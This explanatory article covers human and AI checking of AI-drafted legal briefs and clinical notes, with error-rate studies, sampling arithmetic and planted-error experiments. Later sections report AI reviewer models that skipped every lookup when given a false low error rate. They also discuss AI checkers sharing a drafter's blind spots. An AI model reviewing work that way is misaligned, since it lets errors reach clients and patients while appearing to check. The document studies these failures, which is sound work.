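# Human checking of AI outputs before professional use: spot-checks, full re-checks and the errors that remain

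## What it means to check an AI output, and how often outputs are wrong

Human checking of AI outputs is a professional's review of a text, figure or finding from an AI system before somebody else relies on it. A lawyer checks an AI-drafted brief before it goes to court, and a doctor checks an AI-written consultation note before signing it. Auditors and analysts do the same with summaries and calculations. A draft often takes minutes to produce but can take hours to check, so people are tempted to check some of it and trust the rest. The number of errors that get through depends on how many the draft contained and how the person checked it.

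In a hypothetical example, an associate at a law firm asks an AI system to draft a legal brief. The draft cites 60 cases, and three of the citations are wrong. One is to an invented case, one is to a real case that held the opposite of what the brief claims, and one gives the wrong damages for the right case. The draft also omits a recent decision of the same court that goes against the client. The associate looks up 15 of the citations in a legal database, finds the invented case and removes it. A partner then reads the whole brief, tidies the wording, and sends it to the client with a note that the firm has fully reviewed it. The brief still contains the other two citation errors and omits the recent decision.

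Both lawyers could truthfully claim to have reviewed the brief. "Full review" can refer to how much of a document someone checks or how closely they check it, and the partner didn't specify which in the note.

Each of the 60 citations is an item, meaning one unit that a person can check on its own. In a doctor's note the items are findings and doses, and in an audit file they are mostly figures. The error rate (q) is the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks them, here 3 in 60, or 5 percent. Coverage (c) is the share of items that someone checks. The associate checked 15 of the 60, so her coverage was 25 percent. She did a spot-check, which means checking some items and relying on the rest unchecked. It would have been targeted checking if she had picked her 15 because they looked obscure or because the argument would fail without them.

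Checks also differ in depth. The partner did a read-through, which covered the whole draft without opening the cited cases. In a check against the source, which is deeper, the checker opens the cited case and compares it with the sentence that cites it. Doing that for all 60 citations is a full re-check. An independent redo is deeper still. A second lawyer researches the question from scratch without seeing the AI's draft, then compares the two. The associate and the partner both made primed checks, meaning that they had seen the AI's answer before they judged it.

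Even a checker who opens the source can miss an error. The detection rate (d) is the chance that she notices an error in an item she checks. An escaped error is one still in the work when someone relies on it. The client in the example received three escaped errors, counting the missing decision. In ordinary work nobody knows the detection rate, because missed errors go unrecorded. Researchers measure it with planted errors, which they put into an output on purpose.

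One reason for a low detection rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. The associate shows it if she reads in the draft that a case supports her client and accepts this without checking, when she would have looked for evidence if she had no draft. Complacency is a decline in vigilance, as when she looks up five citations after twenty clean drafts, where she used to look up 15. The two can go together, but a person with automation bias may be fully alert and still trust the machine's answer as if it were a source. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note), mentions a workshop at the UK medicines regulator where delegates described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. The delegates called this a reliance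 bias, but it is complacency as defined here.

### Kinds of error, and what reveals them

AI-drafted briefs became notorious for invented facts. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of citations in AI-written Chinese legal research reports, includes a report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation". The benchmark's verification software could not match this official-sounding title to any statute or regulation. Reading a report through is nearly useless for catching fabricated citations, because they have the same form as real ones. Checking a citation against its source usually takes only one database search.

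*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types: cases that don't exist, case names that don't match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and misrepresented holdings. In its example of a mismatch, an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A checker who typed in the number and saw a real case come up might well have stopped there and missed the error.

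Misdescriptions of real sources take more work to catch than invented sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested the AI research tools of the two big legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. One Lexis+ AI answer presented a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land as valid and cited *Byrd v. State*, but the opinion in that case strikes the law down. Someone who opened the case and searched for the statute would have found it and could easily have approved the citation. Shallow checks are less reliable here, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), because a court opinion can share vocabulary and facts with a proposition it does not support. Magesh and colleagues consider misdescriptions potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because to find one the lawyer has to open the source, understand it, weigh its authority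 and compare it with the claim.

A public tracker cited in Demir (2026), *Commit or Abstain?*, lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Even a correctly described case can be the wrong one to cite. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if the authority licenses the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. A checker can't confirm this just by comparing the citation's wording with the source.

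Some wrong figures are obvious to a reader, while others look plausible. The notes that Fox and colleagues audited included a patient's temperature of 13.7°C, which any attentive reader would catch. In another consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note said "500mg up to four times daily". This is half the maximum dose the doctor prescribed, but it looks normal, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the note with the transcript or the doctor's memory of the conversation.

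A doctor who reads a note before signing it can compare it with her memory of the consultation, so her reading is partly a check against the source, at least while the memory is fresh. In the audit, two of the three AI scribes included physical examination findings in notes of telephone consultations, and the doctor on the call knows that she examined nobody. The partner at the law firm can't check the 60 cases from memory because he has never read them.

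*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the scribe audit, notes that an omission leaves no text to point at. A full re-check that compares every item in the output with its source can therefore be perfect and still miss every omission. To find omissions, the checker has to list what the source establishes and then look for each fact in the output. This is feasible for a consultation, because the transcript is finite. For the brief, the "source" is the whole body of relevant law, and finding the missing decision comes close to redoing the research. A read-through helps only where the remaining text shows that something is missing. One scribe, for instance, produced notes with the advice for gastroenteritis but no diagnosis to explain it.

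### Error rates of AI scribes

Fox and colleagues ran three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the notes (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The share ranged from 21.3 to 42.3 percent across the products, but the products did not all receive the consultations in the same way, and the researchers decline to rank them.

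An AI model searched every note for errors twelve times and proposed 13,678 candidates, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two AI models from different developers then read each remaining candidate alongside the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if that was at all defensible. A candidate counted as a failure if both models upheld it, or if they split and a third upheld it. Only 618 candidates met this standard. A physician on the research team, judging a blind sample, agreed with 20 of 21, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12.

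The remaining errors included wrong content (33.5 percent), additions (29.3 percent) and omissions (23.1 percent), and the rest were misplaced text or unclassified findings. Some were alarming, as when a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in a consultation about chest pain and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Other errors were partly due to the test itself, because the scribes had no patient records and tended to make up missing names, sexes or dates. Without invented identities and dates, the figure falls to 24.8 percent.

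The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. On a sample of 115 notes, a panel of models flagged 27.8 percent. When the researchers told one of those models to keep any finding, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, it flagged 96.5 percent. The researchers acknowledge that neither figure is the true error rate. The lower figure counts only notes with an error that survived a determined attempt to excuse it, while the higher one is closer to what a conscientious doctor faces when signing, since almost every note has something to fix.

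The panel's strictness also partly explains why omissions made up only 23.1 percent of errors in the census, compared with 54 to 86 percent in three audits that relied on human reviewers. The panel upheld 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications but only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions, because a reviewer can nearly always dispute whether a fact belonged in the note. The share of notes with omissions differed less. Physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18 percent of them, compared with 15.4 percent in the census.

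These results don't show that scribes do worse than doctors writing their own notes, because the census had no human-written notes for comparison. A vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite flagged 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same encounters. For the companion paper, the team checked 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The consultations in the census were recorded with actors, drawn from research collections or written for the purpose, so scribes may do better or worse in live clinics.

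### Error rates of legal research tools

The evidence for law is patchier, and the best-known figures are out of date. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three products between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on somewhat more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete, and more than 60 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's answers fell into that category. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* dates LexisNexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel to August 2025, and points out that the study covers neither.

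In a newer test, the benchmarking company Vals AI collected answers to 200 legal research questions in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians graded them without knowing which product had written each one. *VLAIR* defines an accurate answer as one that is substantively correct with no incorrect elements. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 78 and 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80 percent. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71 percent, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Roughly a fifth of the AI answers therefore fell short, although graders could award partial credit, so the score is not a plain count of wrong answers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication, so the results probably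 describe vendors that expected to do well. Vals also has customers among the companies it tested.

For the hypothetical brief, the error rate per citation is more useful than the rate per answer. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate fell from around 25 percent for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. In a brief with 60 citations, those rates would mean about fifteen hallucinated citations, fewer than one, and about four. These numbers exclude misdescribed cases, which the researchers did not count. The models tested were general chatbots, which many attorneys use, and GPT-5.1 is no longer the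 newest model.

Demir's test from October 2026 used newer models and measured misdescription directly. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case blanked out, and the model had to choose the right description from five. The best of six generative models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 88.2 percent right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir then replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". On those questions Gemini still picked a false description 37.8 percent of the time, and the worst model, the much older GPT-4o-mini, did so 85.6 percent of the time. A multiple-choice test with deliberately similar wrong answers will overstate the errors in an ordinary draft, and Demir ran the models on low reasoning settings. But the results suggest that models still tend to choose something close when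 they aren't given the right authority.

Even when an AI system gets few individual claims wrong, a large share of its answers can also contain an error. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research-built systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. They checked each claim in an answer separately and counted it as hallucinated if the reference evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. On questions about European data protection law, one system that used GPT-5 hallucinated 1.5 percent of its claims. But its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and 20.1 percent of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

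## The arithmetic of partial and full checking

The error rate per item gives a rough estimate of how many documents contain an error. If each of a document's N items is wrong with probability q, independently of the rest, then all N are right with probability (1 − q)^N, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 1.5 percent and N at 18, as for the GPT-5 system that Das and colleagues tested, the formula gives a 24 percent chance that an answer contains an error. That is slightly above the share they measured, probably because the answers varied in length and the errors clustered in some of them.

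In the hypothetical brief with 60 citations, q was 5 percent. If q were 1 percent, slightly lower than the rate for the best ChatGPT model that Liu and colleagues tested, an unchecked brief would still have a 45 percent chance of containing at least one wrong citation. At the 6.57 percent they measured for GPT-5.1, the chance would be 98 percent.

### How coverage and detection combine

Suppose the associate picks the citations to check at random and corrects every error she notices. She removes a given error only if she checks that citation, which has probability c, and then notices the error, which has probability d. The error therefore escapes with probability 1 − c·d, and the escaped error rate is

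q(1 − c·d).

Putting this rate in place of q in the earlier formula gives the chance that the finished brief contains at least one escaped error. With 60 citations and q at 1 percent, the results are:

| Check | Share of errors removed (c·d) | Chance that a wrong citation escapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% |
| 10 citations, d = 0.9 | 15% | 40% |
| 30 citations, d = 0.9 | 45% | 28% |
| All 60, d = 0.33 | 33% | 33% |
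| All 60, d = 0.9 | 90% | 6% |

The table shows why "we checked every citation" is a weak assurance. A thousand such briefs would contain about 600 wrong citations. Careful checks of half the citations would remove about 270 of them, while careless checks of every citation would remove only about 200. These figures use illustrative detection rates of 0.9 for careful checks and 0.33 for careless ones, and only tests with planted errors can measure the rates of real checkers.

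The comparison leaves out time, which can reverse the result. If a careful check takes ten minutes and a quick search for the case name takes one, an associate with an hour can search for all 60 citations and remove a third of the errors, or check six carefully and remove 9 percent. The quick searches may well be the best use of that hour, provided nobody mistakes them for a full re-check. The errors they leave will mostly be misdescriptions of real cases.

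An associate who checks 15 of the 60 citations at random leaves three quarters of the errors in place on average, even if she checks those 15 perfectly. She can do better only by choosing citations that are more likely to contain errors, because c in the formula is the share of the *errors* that fall among the checked items. Under random selection, this share equals coverage on average, and targeted checking is meant to make it larger. The formula covers only items in the draft, so it doesn't account for omissions like the missing decision in the example.

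### Repairing errors and deciding whether to go on

Checking ten of the 60 citations does little to reduce errors if the associate only fixes the ones she finds. But the spot-check can also help her decide what to do about the other 50. She checks the rest if the ten contain an error and stops if they don't. A standard from ASTM, which publishes technical standards for industry, describes a version of this called rectifying inspection. When a batch of goods fails the sample test, inspectors go through the whole batch and remove the bad items.

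A spot-check is more likely to expose a draft with many errors than one with only a few. Suppose the associate checks ten of the 60 citations at random and recognizes every false one she checks. If one of the 60 is false, the chance that she sees no error is 50/60, or 83 percent. If three are false, it is (50 × 49 × 48)/(60 × 59 × 58), or 57 percent. If fourteen are false, it falls to 5 percent. Ten clean citations are therefore decent evidence that the brief doesn't contain many errors, but they can't rule out three.

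The chance of catching an error rises slowly with more lookups. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, the associate needs 11 lookups if fourteen citations are false, 38 if three are false and 57 if only one is. A lawyer who wants to reliably catch even a single invented case would therefore have to check almost every citation. Spot-checks are less reliable still if the associate doesn't notice every error she looks at. If she notices only a third of them, ten lookups will miss a single false citation about 94 percent of the time.

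The associate in the example checked 15 of the brief's 60 citations. Three of the 60 were false, so she had a 59 percent chance of finding at least one, and she found one. Her real mistake was to stop checking after she removed it. One error in 15 suggests an error rate of around 7 percent, or about three more errors among the 45 citations she hadn't checked. There were two. A sample of 15 is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but once she found an invented case, she should have checked the other citations in the database.

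### The rule of three

If a sample of n independent items contains no errors, one can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. When the error rate is q, the chance that all n items are right is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule of three to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 article by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A run of operations without complications may be too short to show that a technique is safe. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies the rule to proofreading. If a reader finds no typos in 20 pages, the chance that any given page has one is probably below 15 percent. After 200 clean pages, the limit drops to 1.5 percent.

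For ten clean citations, the upper limit on the error rate is 30 percent (26 percent by the exact formula). A firm that wants to claim that the AI system's general error rate is below 1 percent needs 300 clean citations, or five complete briefs of 60 citations each. If the associate checks all 60 citations in one brief perfectly and finds no errors, she knows that this brief has no false citations, but the system's error rate on similar briefs could still be as high as 5 percent.

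Cook's example also depends on the proofreader noticing typos. If the checker notices only a share d of the errors, finding none in n items limits q·d, so the limit on the error rate q becomes 3/(n·d). At a detection rate of 0.33, finding no errors in a hundred citations shows only that the error rate is probably below 9 percent.

People can go wrong by treating the upper limit as a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that conservative upper limits may backfire in later decisions. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with prior knowledge. The simplest version assumes at the start that every error rate is equally likely. After ten citations with no errors, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one is right, so the estimated error rate is about 8 percent. Someone who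 had read the results of Liu and colleagues would start by expecting lower rates and end up with an estimate below 8 percent.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that a factory should usually inspect either all of the parts it buys or none of them. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (1989), the Spanish edition of his book *Out of the Crisis*, he compares the cost of inspecting one part, k1, with the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it, k2. The factory should inspect no parts if the share of defective parts will be below k1/k2 even in the worst batch, and every part if that share will be above k1/k2 even in the best batch.

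Inspecting a part costs k1 and saves k2 with probability q, so inspection saves money on average when q·k2 is greater than k1. If every part has the same chance of being defective, this is true of all the parts or none of them. Inspecting only a third of them would therefore waste money, either by inspecting that third or by not inspecting the rest.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, when a repair cost $30. Testing them all would save money only if more than 1 percent were defective. The actual rate was 0.015 percent, so the tests wasted $17.76 on every set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking every transaction would save money if more than 0.05 percent were wrong. The actual rate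 was 0.1 percent, so the store should have checked them all.

A law firm could do the same calculation. If looking up a citation takes six minutes and a false citation in a filed brief creates 20 hours of work, the break-even error rate is 0.5 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the firm should look up all 60 citations. If lookups catch only a fraction d of false citations, the break-even rate rises to k1/(d·k2). When d is 0.9, that is 0.56 percent, and the firm should still look up all 60. When d is 0.33, it is 1.5 percent, and the lookups take more time than they save, though improving the check may be better than dropping it.

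Several of Deming's assumptions fit a law firm badly. His factory tests every finished product before it leaves the plant, so it always catches a defective part there, and k2 is only the cost of repair. A brief gets no such test before the other side and the judge read it, so k2 must also include sanctions or the loss of a client. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, finds no fault with Deming's formula but notes that damage to a company's reputation makes up most of the cost of accepting a defective part and is hard to quantify.

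The rule also requires the factory to know the error rate and be sure it is stable. Deming writes that a policy of no inspection is not for people in ignorance. He expects the buyer and the supplier to keep control charts, which plot the share of defective parts over time. SPC for Excel likewise advises a company that has stopped routine inspection to keep testing enough material to be sure the supplier's process is under control. Few law firms monitor their AI tools in any similar way.

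Deming also claims that when a process is under statistical control, a sample from a batch provides no information about the rest of the batch, though he admits this sounds incredible. If every citation has a 1 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, then finding ten good ones doesn't change the odds for the eleventh. A spot-check can therefore help someone decide whether to go on checking only if the error rate is unknown or varies from one draft to the next.

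For example, suppose a lookup takes six minutes and never misses an error, and an escaped error wastes two hours, so the break-even rate is 5 percent. In one firm, 3.4 percent of citations are false in every kind of brief. In another, the rate is 1 percent in nine briefs out of ten and 25 percent in the tenth, perhaps in an obscure area of law, so the average is also 3.4 percent. The table gives the expected minutes lost per brief to lookups and escaped errors combined.

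| Policy | Same rate in every brief | Rate varies between briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 245 | 245 |
| Check all 60 citations | 360 | 360 |
| Check ten, and the rest if any is false | 292 | 171 |

When the error rate is the same everywhere, checking nothing is cheapest. When it varies, checking a sample is clearly the best policy, because it catches most of the bad briefs and leaves most of the good ones alone. AI drafting is probably more like the second firm, since error rates differ between systems, tasks and areas of law, and a lawyer rarely knows in advance which kind of draft she has.

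Sampling also adds little when errors are very rare. Baudin gives the example of a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. A new delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6 percent chance of being perfect, and inspecting 260 of them raises that to 99.7 percent.

### Lijo's model of checking time

Deming's inspector either tests a part or doesn't, but a professional can also decide how long to look, which affects the detection rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models this with a result from search theory, first developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. He treats the draft as a single unit that contains at most one serious error, so q is now the chance that the whole draft is defective. If an error is present, a checker takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is five minutes, she finds 63 percent of errors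 in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen.

How long should she look? Before she starts, the chance that the draft has an error she will still not have found after V minutes is q·e^(−V/κ). One more minute would find that error with a probability of about 1/κ. Finding it saves the cost of an escaped error, C, minus the cost of repairing it now, R. The extra minute is worth spending as long as the expected saving is more than a minute, so she should stop when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to

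q† = κ/(C − R).

Lijo shows that this takes κ·ln(q/q†) minutes if q is above the break-even error rate q†, and that she shouldn't check at all if q is below it. In his example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, so the break-even rate is 0.85 percent. The five minutes are only illustrative. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took 109 minutes to review a piece of work.

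In this model, a better AI system can shorten the best checking time without reducing the share of drafts that go out with an error. If 10 percent of drafts are defective, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. If a better system lowers the defect rate to 1 percent, the best checking time falls to less than a minute, but 0.85 percent of drafts still go out with an error. That share falls only once the system's error rate drops below 0.85 percent and the checker stops checking.

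This holds only if people adjust their checking to the quality of the system. If a firm made its associates check every citation with the same care whatever the system, escaped errors would fall in proportion to q, as in the formula q(1 − c·d). But clinicians who check less as their AI scribe proves reliable are doing roughly what the model recommends, and their patients may see little of the benefit. Making errors quicker to find would help patients more. If links to the sources cut κ from five minutes to two and a half, the share of drafts that go out with an error would also halve.

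To stop checking safely, the user has to know that q is below the break-even rate. If that rate is 0.85 percent, then by the rule of three the user needs 352 drafts of the same kind, all checked and all free of errors. The checks would also have to be good enough to find errors.

#### Why over-trust looks efficient

Suppose 10 percent of drafts are defective but the checker believes that only 1 percent are. She therefore checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85 to 8.5 percent. She saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but the additional errors later take up about 46 minutes per draft, often of someone else's time, for a net loss of around 33 minutes. In general, a checker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided she still checks at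 all.

Too much suspicion does less harm than too little. In this example, a checker who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten wastes seven minutes per draft. This is a good reason to err on the side of distrust, at least when missing an error is much worse than spending time on a check.

Most of the exact formulas depend on the assumed shape of the search. When Lijo tried other shapes, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors shifted. But he proves that for any shape, over-trust never makes the work slower or reduces the errors left in it. The assumption of one error per draft is harder to apply to a brief with 60 citations, where finding one error should raise suspicion of others.

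Lijo cites some evidence from people that fits, an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got 84.5 percent of answers right, while those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and got 60 percent right. Dividing the minutes saved by the increase in the share of wrong answers gives what Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, here about 47 minutes. AI help on this task saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. But he points out that the consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or checked little because wrong answers in an experiment had no consequences for them.

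### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of his predictions, that checking rises with the error rate and that over-trust makes work faster and worse. His reviewers were instances of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Each reviewer received a one-page brief that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' financial statements one at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure. Each brief contained no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The prompt counted each lookup as three minutes of time and each missed error as ten hours, so checking everything saved time on average when more than 4.5 percent of drafts were defective.

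When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they checked more as it rose, but in 96 percent of reviews they made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 percent, three quarters of them checked nothing, and from 10 percent upwards they all checked everything. The search model predicts a gradual increase, so the reviewers behaved more like Deming's factory. A few lookups could have helped those who checked nothing, since in a separate part of the experiment one lookup caught 32 percent of the planted errors and three caught 48 percent.

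Lijo then gave reviewers 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent. When he told them the true rate, they caught every error. When he told them that the rate was 3 percent, 29 of the 40 reviews involved no lookups, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5 percent of the briefs. By the time values in the prompt, the reviewers saved 21 minutes per brief but caused a later loss of 135 minutes.

The harm came entirely from a collapse in coverage. Every reviewer that opened a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, so the detection rate on checked items stayed at 100 percent. Every escaped error came from a review that never opened such a line. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

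Unsurprisingly, a reviewer that can do arithmetic follows the costs and error rates in its prompt. The test shows that a false error rate is enough to disable such a reviewer, which matters for firms that use one AI system to check another. A tired associate has no stated price per lookup and may also misread what she opens. The experiment was small and covered one reviewer model and one kind of task. The figures could be looked up exactly, whereas judging whether a court opinion supports a sentence takes interpretation. Lijo fixed his hypotheses before the main run but did not register them externally.

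### Errors that cluster

Most of the formulas above assume that errors are independent. Real errors often come in groups, for instance when an AI system misunderstands one doctrine and then misdescribes six cases about it.

Within a single brief, clustering does not make a spot-check less likely to find a false citation if the selection is random. Ten random lookups have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of fourteen false citations, wherever they are. But if all fourteen are in the last section and the associate checks the first ten citations in the brief, she will miss them all.

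The results can change greatly if errors are concentrated in a few briefs. In an extreme case, one brief in a hundred contains only false citations and the rest contain none, so 1 percent of all citations are false. The chance that an unchecked brief contains an error is then 1 percent instead of 45 percent. Spot-checks work best in this case, because one lookup at a detection rate of 0.9 exposes a bad brief nine times in ten. If errors are instead independent and occur at a known rate of 1 percent, the same lookup gives no information about the other 59 citations.

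Clean records, however, are much weaker evidence when errors cluster. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Survey statisticians roughly correct for groups of similar items by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose a firm checks 300 citations, 60 in each of five briefs, and finds no errors. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 43 independent citations, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1 percent to 7 percent.

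In Lijo's experiment, the AI model that wrote the unaltered drafts made no errors in 140 briefs, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at 2.1 percent. That would be low enough to skip the review at the prompt's prices, where the break-even rate is 4.5 percent. But the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo calls it generous to count them as independent. If each set counted only once, the limit would be around 14 percent, far above break-even.

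The probability also has to stay constant, but it can change when vendors update their products. Among the ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations about five times as often as the best earlier model. A firm that had certified the earlier model after checking hundreds of citations and finding no errors would have had to repeat the checks for GPT-5.1.

### Errors that drafter and checker share

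If two checkers each catch 70 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, 9 percent of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. In general, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between their misses. The covariance is positive when they tend to miss the same errors, and in that case more than 9 percent get past both.

Suppose that two checkers both miss the same 20 percent of errors, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated summary of a case, and that each catches 87.5 percent of the rest. Each catches 70 percent overall, so testing either one alone would not reveal the shared blind spot. Together they miss about 21 percent of the errors, compared with 9 percent if they missed errors independently. A third checker with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 20 percent, and adding more such checkers could not bring it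 below 20.

The drafter can also share the checker's blind spot. An AI system that misreads an opinion while drafting may misread it again when checking the draft, and so may another system trained on similar text. The draft then contains the errors that the checker is worst at finding, so a detection rate measured on other errors will be too high. Redoing the work independently has the same problem, because it exposes an error only where the two answers differ. If both versions of the research rely on the same overruled case, comparing them will not reveal the error.

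Lijo's experiment could not have revealed this. His drafter and reviewer were both Claude models, but he planted the errors that the reviewer had to find. They did not come from the drafter's misunderstandings, so there was no reason to expect the reviewer to share them.

When checkers tend to miss the same errors, a second checker's independence can matter more than skill. In the example with the common blind spot, adding a second checker who catches 70 percent of errors leaves 21 percent uncaught. Adding one who catches only 50 percent, but whose misses are independent of the first checker's, leaves 15 percent.

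## Experiments with planted errors: how many do checkers catch?

The detection rates used so far, 0.9 for careful checks and 0.33 for careless ones, were illustrative. In several experiments, people caught only about a third of the planted errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, so applying it to lawyers or auditors takes some guesswork.

### The aviation experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers monitored instruments long before people used chatbots for professional work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with such a computer to people who did it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

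Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had a computerized monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

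The eight flights contained 100 events. The monitor gave no alert for six of them and wrong instructions for another six. On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six events without alerts, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught every error by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent of the group followed all six.

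Skitka distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. A lawyer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a recent decision because the AI draft left it out. She makes an error of commission if she keeps an invented case because the draft cited it.

The monitor still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the monitor was right and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the monitor did better, which is true of the twelve failures but not of the whole task. On these figures, the monitor would have stopped helping if it had failed on about a fifth of events and students had treated it the same way.

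The monitor was right about 94 percent of the time, but the students guessed 81 or 82 percent on average, so exaggerated faith in it can't explain their errors. Most of them still followed it when the gauges disagreed, even though they believed it failed almost one time in five. Lijo's AI reviewers, by contrast, stopped looking things up when he told them that errors were rare.

In a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine usually handles well, and may never look at a gauge or may look without taking in what it shows. Both effects occurred in experts as well as novices, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice and instructions to be careful do not reliably prevent them.

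Checking the source took only a glance in the simulator, whereas a lawyer has to open an opinion and read it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, increases when outputs are harder to verify.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

The experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) is much closer to how professionals now use AI. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 messages from simulated patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood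 clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

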